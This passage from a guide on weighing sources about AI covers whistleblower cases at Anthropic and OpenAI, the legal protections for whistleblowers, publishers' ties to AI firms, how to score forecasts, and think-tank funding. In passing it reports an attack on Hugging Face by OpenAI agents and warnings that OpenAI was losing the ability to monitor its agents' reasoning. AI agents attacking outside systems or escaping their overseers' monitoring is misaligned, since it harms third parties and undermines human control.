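Compiling the claims in the *Files* doesn't make them any more certain. If five entries rely on the same magazine profile, they still have one source. The groups also chose entries because they thought OpenAI had behaved badly, so they probably didn't look as hard for examples of the company keeping its word. They said they had taken no money or help from Musk, Anthropic or OpenAI's other competitors, which addresses concerns about rivals' influence but not about how the groups selected entries. The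 *Files* are most useful as an index to the original reports.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some insiders go straight to the public. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. More than 100 million people saw the posts, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune.

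Coxon's three years of work covered both companies. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He could speak from experience about how both companies train models, but he had seen much less of Anthropic than Fortune's headline suggested with the phrase "3 years of working at the lab".

His best-known sentence was also reported inaccurately. He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but CBS News reported this as his own warning. He may well agree with them, but the two claims need different evidence, because a former employee is well placed to report what colleagues believe but no better placed than many outside researchers to predict human extinction.

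Colleagues supported the first claim. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there, so he had more to lose by agreeing.

Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly is less well supported. He published no documents and described no particular breach. In the Axios interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. The admission makes him more credible, since someone out to damage Anthropic would be unlikely to have volunteered it, but it also means he shouldn't be cited as a witness to misconduct. As for his motives, he gave up money by leaving two months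 before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke this story too. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Journal's report that, according to people familiar with the matter, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

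The researchers published their side on 8 October in posts on X and an open letter. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the nonprofit evaluator METR while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

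Balesni gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story. The letter also said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances.

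OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, but gave no details, saying employment matters are private.

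The two sides agree that OpenAI fired all three researchers and that its complaint concerned information. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason they were fired. Outsiders can't settle either question without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. OpenAI's silence about the details is normal for an employer, but it leaves the researchers unable to rebut the claim of an additional breach unless the company told them privately what it was. Korbak's explanation of the motive is an inference, which he signals with "I believe". Mowshowitz noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is understandable given OpenAI's exit agreements, but it is evidence about the company's reputation, not about these three people.

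Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. In the statement published in Financial Express, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors but did not name them. METR was among the four evaluators with signed agreements by November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is evidence against their fear, although the publicity may have made it harder for OpenAI to pull back.

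In a similar case earlier, The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that nobody outside knew what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his "leak" was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive material. He thought he was fired partly because of a memo he had sent the board about poor security, but OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. In both cases a safety researcher and the company disagreed about what counts as confidential. A clear written rule on what staff may share with outside safety researchers would prevent some of these disputes and make the rest easier to judge.

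### What the law protects

American law gives an employee more protection for telling a government than for telling a journalist or a nonprofit. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger, but each part of the protection has a limit:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer or accountant who comes across a problem may have to rely on older and more general laws.
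- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act.
- The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

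On a plain reading, SB 53 does not protect conversations with METR, even about a serious danger. Korbak's warnings to his own managers are more likely to be protected, because he worked on safety and managers are among the recipients the law lists. He would still have to show that losing the ability to see how models reason is a specific and substantial danger, and a court might consider that too general.

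Other laws fill some of the gaps. Federal rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, which is why the whistleblowers of 2024 took OpenAI's agreements there. Federal trade secret law protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation, but not someone who gives the same document to a newspaper. Many harmful or reckless decisions about AI also break no law, so there may be no violation to report. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report dangers of this kind.

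The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, go further in that they can protect someone who goes to the press. That person must usually have first reported the problem through official channels without result, or have good reason to think the danger is imminent.

These limits affect the news readers get. People with a strong case have a legal reason to take it to an official, who may never publish it, and those who talk to a reporter usually need to stay anonymous.

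### The press's own interests

Many publishers now do business with the companies they cover. The AP made a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2023. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, made one in May 2024 that the Journal valued at over $250 million across five years. Vox Media signed a deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after Piper's second story. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay for new Axios local newsrooms in four cities.

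Other publishers are suing AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, so it gains if readers see OpenAI as careless with other people's property. An outlet's owner can also have ties to an AI company. Marc Benioff, for example, owns TIME and runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.

These ties don't determine what a newsroom prints. The Journal broke the stories about GPT-6.1 Astra and the three dismissals, both presumably unwelcome to OpenAI, while its owner had a contract with the company. Any harm is more likely to be in stories that nobody pursued, which readers can't see.

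A reporter's dependence on access is harder to detect than a contract. A reporter who covers one company for years needs its staff to answer calls, and the company can give the next exclusive to a rival reporter. One warning sign is a run of exclusives in which everyone quoted works for the company or supports it. Reporters who rely on disgruntled employees have the opposite problem, because they may lose their sources if they publish a story that makes the company look good.

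Philanthropy also pays for some AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters, pays for their placements in established newsrooms and publishes Transformer. It has received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk, and says its funders have no say over coverage. Even if funders never see a draft, their money increases the number of reporters who consider catastrophic risk worth covering. Readers should know about this, though it isn't obviously a bias, since advertising and subscriptions also favour some subjects over others.

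Good outlets disclose such ties inside the story, next to the company's name. Vox discloses Vox Media's agreement with OpenAI, and has also disclosed that an early investor in Anthropic helps fund Future Perfect, the section Piper wrote for. The Times mentions its lawsuit in articles about OpenAI, and the Journal mentions News Corp's contract. A general statement on a separate web page is much weaker, because few people look for it. Neither of Mills' revenue stories for Axios mentions OpenAI's funding of the local newsrooms. There is no sign that the funding affected them, and the second story was unwelcome news for OpenAI's investors, but Axios could easily have added a sentence disclosing it.

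Research on AI journalism has mostly examined whom reporters quote and what they write about, not how often they are right. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In 2022, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined more than 50 articles and listed 18 common faults, such as repeating a company's claims without checking them. They were collecting examples, so their list can't show how common bad articles are. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and there has been far more AI coverage since.

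The closest thing to an error rate comes from local news. Scott Maier asked people who had appeared in stories in 14 American newspapers whether the stories were accurate. He reported in 2005 that they found errors in 61% of the stories. Some of those errors were trivial, and others were matters of opinion, such as a complaint that a story had left something out. The same method would work for AI coverage, at least for stories that name their sources.

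## Commentators and forecasters, and how to score them

Unlike reporters, commentators mostly work with facts that are already public. They read system cards that few reporters have time to finish, compare them with earlier ones and argue about how to interpret the numbers. Many also make predictions, which readers can score more strictly than arguments.

### What close readers find

Zvi Mowshowitz publishes a long weekly round-up of AI news, plus separate posts on system cards and policies. He expects superintelligence to go very badly if anyone builds it soon. He compared METR's figure of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic with the company's own system cards. The estimate had gone from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to about 1.7 in a Haiku model's card, and the rest of the increase to 1.9 came from adding scores for new internal models.

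Mowshowitz's claim that OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged is easy to check, and it holds up. The announcement he quotes offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

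Other judgements are matters of taste. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful than its predecessor in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. Another heavy user could reasonably disagree. Mowshowitz also has influence over grants, and in *AI #196* he gave thanks that people trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in.

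Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models won't lead to AGI by themselves. One of his high-confidence predictions for 2025 was that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage (Marcus, 2025). By his own account, no system did, and perhaps none solved any. He was also right that AGI wouldn't arrive that year. Elon Musk had guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025.

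In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus then predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027 either, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. Within a year, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive were both saying that AGI had arrived. His prediction about AGI's arrival is still unresolved, and the outcome will depend on whose definition of AGI the judge accepts.

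Ramez Naam takes AI progress seriously but doubts that it will accelerate out of control. In September he claimed that progress wasn't yet speeding up. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that claim, but the evidence from OpenAI is more favorable to it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's on its own models in November and found only a small increase in their rate of progress.

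In his later post on task lengths, Naam calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and broken tools, which is a good sign in a commentator because it weakened his own argument.

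Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, summarises research papers and comments on them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his commentary is informed but not independent. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, matching or exceeding the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research was sceptical in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and had to make the forecast more precise before assessing it. As of early December 2026, the deadline hasn't passed. Models have produced remarkable mathematics, but Anthropic's description also covers biology and engineering.

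### Dates, rules and probabilities

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a rule for deciding whether the event happened, and a probability. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The forecast has a date, around May 2027, and either event would be obvious. But "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, so if neither event happens by then, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong, or by how much.

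With a probability, the standard measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

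Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 95% to sound surer, it worsens to about 0.27.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 events, about 14 of them should happen. Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

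Brier scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, behind superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, scored 0.134 on another set of questions. Its higher score doesn't necessarily make it the worse forecaster, because its questions may have been harder.

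### AI 2027 and its grade

The AI Futures Project is a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding completely and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that 2027 was the most likely single year, not the median. His post *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, with about a four in five chance that progress would be slower. Many people who knew only the title took it as a plain prediction.

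AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Some of the results behind that figure were:

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's run rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
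- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario had a company reaching that value in June.
- **Time horizons.** Progress was at 1.04 times the predicted pace or 0.66 times, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The project had published a graph with an error in it.

The 65% also depends on how the project averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project sensibly preferred the lower figures because computing power matters less than what companies manage to do with it.

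The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Progress in how much AI was speeding up AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of the predicted amount. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, before METR's trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. It said the grade was "arguably" too harsh, because correcting the starting point made the later progress look small. That is fair about progress during 2025, but the mistaken starting point was also part of the forecast.

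People outside the project made similar mistakes. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

The project's dates have since moved a long way, in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model with later dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought them forward again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little and felt "somewhat more confident". Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made the largest change of the year.

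| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 in the scenario, with later medians for the authors |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than the previous model gave |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
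| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think 2027 likely; Lifland's median had been about 2030 |

The dates in the table aren't directly comparable because the milestone changes. Part of the April shift also came from Kokotajlo reducing the time horizon he assumed an AI would need to replace human coders, from three years to one.

The November change came mostly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. One such miss proves little, since events with a 4% chance should happen once in 25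 times. But the speed-up is the quantity that matters most to the project's dates, and Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model without reaching a firm conclusion.

I would put less weight on the November dates than the authors do. The dates depend heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, which redacted much of it, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the speed-up may not be general. Mowshowitz, who shares most of the group's fears, thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. Neither forecast will be easy to settle. Lifland and colleagues define the milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI, and no company is likely to run that experiment.

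### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Participants have mostly underestimated AI progress. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, the panel expected 14%, but a model reached 33%. By May 2026, models had also nearly reached the panel's median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. In earlier work, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

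The median doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute plans to find out which forecasters were most accurate and what they expect next, which should be more informative than the median.

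Murphy and colleagues also reported that the experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. This may already have happened, because a year later an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, with Claude. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had since cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

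If the proof stands, the 60% gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although few people who gave that answer probably expected the event within a year. The score doesn't reflect this because the question asked only about 2040. A better survey would ask for the probability by several dates. The rule for settling the question also matters. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication, so a question about the prize would stay open long after a question about a checked proof had closed.

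Summaries of the panel, like other summaries, are best checked against the full report. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complained that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if AI could replace them, but its complaint is easy to check because both texts are public.

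Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines its users' answers into a single date for AGI. That date moved decades closer in the early 2020s, then a few years further away in 2025. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but this date is easy to misread because the site's main AGI question requires a system that can also assemble a complicated model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore push the date back even in a year when AI improved at almost everything done on a computer.

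### What spoils a record

Vague predictions are very hard to disprove. Marcus predicted that in 2026 people would come to see 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. He added that valuations might rise before they fell, so neither a boom nor a crash in 2026 could prove him wrong.

Forecasters who grade themselves tend to settle doubtful cases in their own favour. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He had given himself seven out of seven for 2024, but a critic who regraded those predictions gave him 3.25. Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, and the critic counted more than 20. He had also predicted "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI released no GPT-5 in 2024, but it did release its first reasoning model, which the critic considered a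 massive advance. Marcus called the regrading uncharitable. His complaint was reasonable for the GPT-5 prediction, because he had stated the test in brackets in advance and his prediction passed it.

A much larger check of Marcus, posted by davegoldblatt, used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from his newsletter and judge them as of March 2026. It found him right more often than wrong, and most reliable on specific technical criticisms. The result isn't final, because models can misread claims and these two come from companies that Marcus criticises. But the check covers the whole newsletter rather than a selection of predictions made by Marcus or a critic.

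Self-grading can work if the forecaster publishes every prediction and its verdict. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. This isn't comparable with Marcus' 16 out of 17, because the predictions differ in difficulty. "There will be no AGI this year" has been a safe bet every year so far, while a forecast that a particular new thing will happen within 12 months usually isn't. Neither record includes probabilities, so neither can show whether the forecaster knew which predictions were risky.

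People who expected fast progress have made clear mistakes too. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reviews the essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published after OpenAI fired him. He predicted that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, which the scorecard marks as wrong because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. His best-known prediction, AGI by 2027, was still open.

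People who are alarmed about AI also don't always forecast progress that is too fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies how AI could escape human control, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, built an influential forecast in 2020 that got the growth in spending on computing about right. But according to a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Her model had many inputs, but the error in that one was enough to make the forecast inaccurate.

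Audiences make this worse, because confident claims spread more widely than ranges. The AI Futures Project's November update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but its authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and call their analysis of what went wrong with their model highly preliminary. Sceptics' readers also reward confidence, and a headline saying that AI has hit a wall will attract more readers than one giving a 60% chance that progress will slow.

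## Think tanks and campaign groups, their money and their aims

Unlike forecasters, who mostly want to be right, think tanks and campaign groups usually also want a particular policy, such as a new law, a weaker law or a ban on superintelligence, and funders pay them to work for it. Reporters and officials rely on their evidence, so readers need to know who funds them and what they want.

### Types of group

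A research institute starts with a question and publishes what it finds, while a campaign group works to bring about an outcome it already wants. An industry-funded group gets much of its money from companies or investors whose business its work affects. Such a group can easily also be a research institute or a campaign group, because "industry-funded" describes its money rather than its work.

The Future of Life Institute is both a research institute and a campaign group. It calls itself the "world's oldest and largest AI think tank" in the press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and the same web page advertises its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The release announces the grades in an edition of the institute's AI Safety Index and quotes its president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated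 than restaurants".

| Group | Type | Aim | Main funders | Product that others use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Research and campaigning | Prevent extreme risks from technology, above all superintelligence | A very large cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021; Elon Musk in its early years | AI Safety Index |
| Encode | Campaigning | Pass laws on AI safety and present harms | Foundations, including Omidyar Network | Court brief on OpenAI's restructuring |
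| ControlAI | Campaigning | Stop the development of superintelligence | Donors and philanthropy | Public list of legislators who support its campaign |
| AI Now Institute | Research and campaigning | Reduce the power of large technology companies | Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur | Regular reports on the state of the industry |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Research | Help governments manage the risks of advanced AI | Philanthropy, including Coefficient Giving | Comparison of what developers disclose about models' reasoning |
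| Tech Oversight Project | Campaigning | Rein in large technology companies | Omidyar Network, among others | *The OpenAI Files*, with the Midas Project |
| Leading the Future | Campaigning, industry-funded | Elect politicians who favour light national rules on AI | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Spending reports that the law requires |
| Center for Data Innovation | Research, partly industry-funded | Oppose rules it thinks would hold back AI; sceptical of existential risk | Its parent think tank, which takes money from technology companies and foundations | Comparisons of countries' strength in AI |

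Leading the Future is the easiest of these to trace because it is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but has to name its donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that donors have funded the group with $125 million. According to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, that was the group's own total for its whole network in the second half of 2025, while its main committee had reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that it raised $50.3 million. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run advertisements without naming its donors.

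Its main rival, Public First Action, supports candidates who want stricter rules and campaigns for more transparency from AI companies. It is a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, although Scripps calls it a super PAC. Federal election law doesn't require it to name its own donors, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) explains. In April 2026, Anthropic was the only donor it had disclosed. Its funding later reached $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps.

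### How money can bias findings

Funders can influence research more by choosing which questions get studied than by asking for false figures, which they rarely need to do. A group with a grant to study catastrophic risk will look at biological weapons before software that wrongly denies people welfare payments, while a group that depends on technology companies is more likely to calculate what a new rule would cost those companies. Both groups could do accurate work and still give the public a lopsided picture.

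Hiring can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. People who think AI could kill everyone apply to work at institutes that study this, and the institutes prefer applicants who care about the subject. After a few rounds of hiring, perhaps nobody there is inclined to ask whether the basic worry is exaggerated. The same happens at a think tank whose staff all believe that regulation holds back innovation.

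Bias is hardest to detect in what a group doesn't publish. If a study finds that a policy the group has promoted doesn't work, the group may move on to another project without publishing the findings.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Tobacco is an extreme case, so we shouldn't expect a gap that large among AI think tanks. But the study is still relevant to them because much of their work, like these reviews, consists of summarising existing research.

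Such a bias in AI research would be easier to detect if groups published a full list of their grants with amounts, their research plans before the results, and a record of abandoned projects. Without these, a reader can still check whether a group has ever published something unwelcome to its funders, and compare its conclusions with those of a group with different funders. If every result suits the funders, that doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to look for unpublished results.

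### Shared funders

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and RAND's work on AI, and it also supports journalism about AI. Critics say the monitors look separate but are closer to a single network. Politico made a version of this case in October 2023, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another nonprofit, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies.

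The network also has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, though he has said he moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Jaan Tallinn, another large funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. His ties to both organizations are relevant to the institute's index, which ranks Anthropic first, even though outside reviewers gave the grades.

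Defenders of this funding usually reply that funders don't choose the findings, and that for years hardly anyone else would pay for this work. A forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy helped fund offers some evidence for the first claim, because one of its estimates was lower than a funder seeking only alarming results would likely have wanted. In the results, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

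The reply is more convincing for individual results than for the field as a whole. An awkward finding shows that a grantee can publish one, but it doesn't show which projects never got a grant. Agreement between two Coefficient grantees is also not fully independent confirmation.

Like safety-minded groups, critics of large technology companies share funders. Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, has funded both Encode and the Tech Oversight Project.

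### Friendly voices

Companies and their investors can also pay for opinions they like, and they usually have more money. Leading the Future is open about its aim, and its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026) that it supports policymakers who want "a smart national regulatory framework for AI". But the newspaper reported that its advertisements would focus on subjects such as the economy and immigration, and might not mention AI. Voters could see them without learning that AI investors had paid for them to influence AI policy.

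The group spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary in June 2026. Other groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that by November, Public First had spent over $63 million on the midterm elections and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported, citing WIRED, that the group lost most of its competitive races.

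In reply to the general charge, companies can fairly say that they know the technology, that the rules will apply to them, and that a group may have held its views long before a company paid it. People at the same company also don't all want the same thing. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future. It also reports that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives set up to oppose Leading the Future, advertises support from current and former OpenAI employees.

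That answer works less well for money that audiences can't see. WIRED reported that Build American AI was behind a campaign that paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Even if the warnings are right, people who follow an influencer expect to hear that person's own view, and they would want to know about a payment from a group with undisclosed donors.

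Grants to nonprofits are harder to judge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found nonprofit leaders uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation has a very large endowment, and all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board. A charity hoping for a grant has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI, and if it said little, outsiders would not know why.

### The dispute over motive

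In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claims, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

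Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but the charge about start-ups fits that law poorly because most of its duties fall only on large developers. The charge is more plausible if narrowed to large rivals that had published little, since complying should cost them more than it costs Anthropic.

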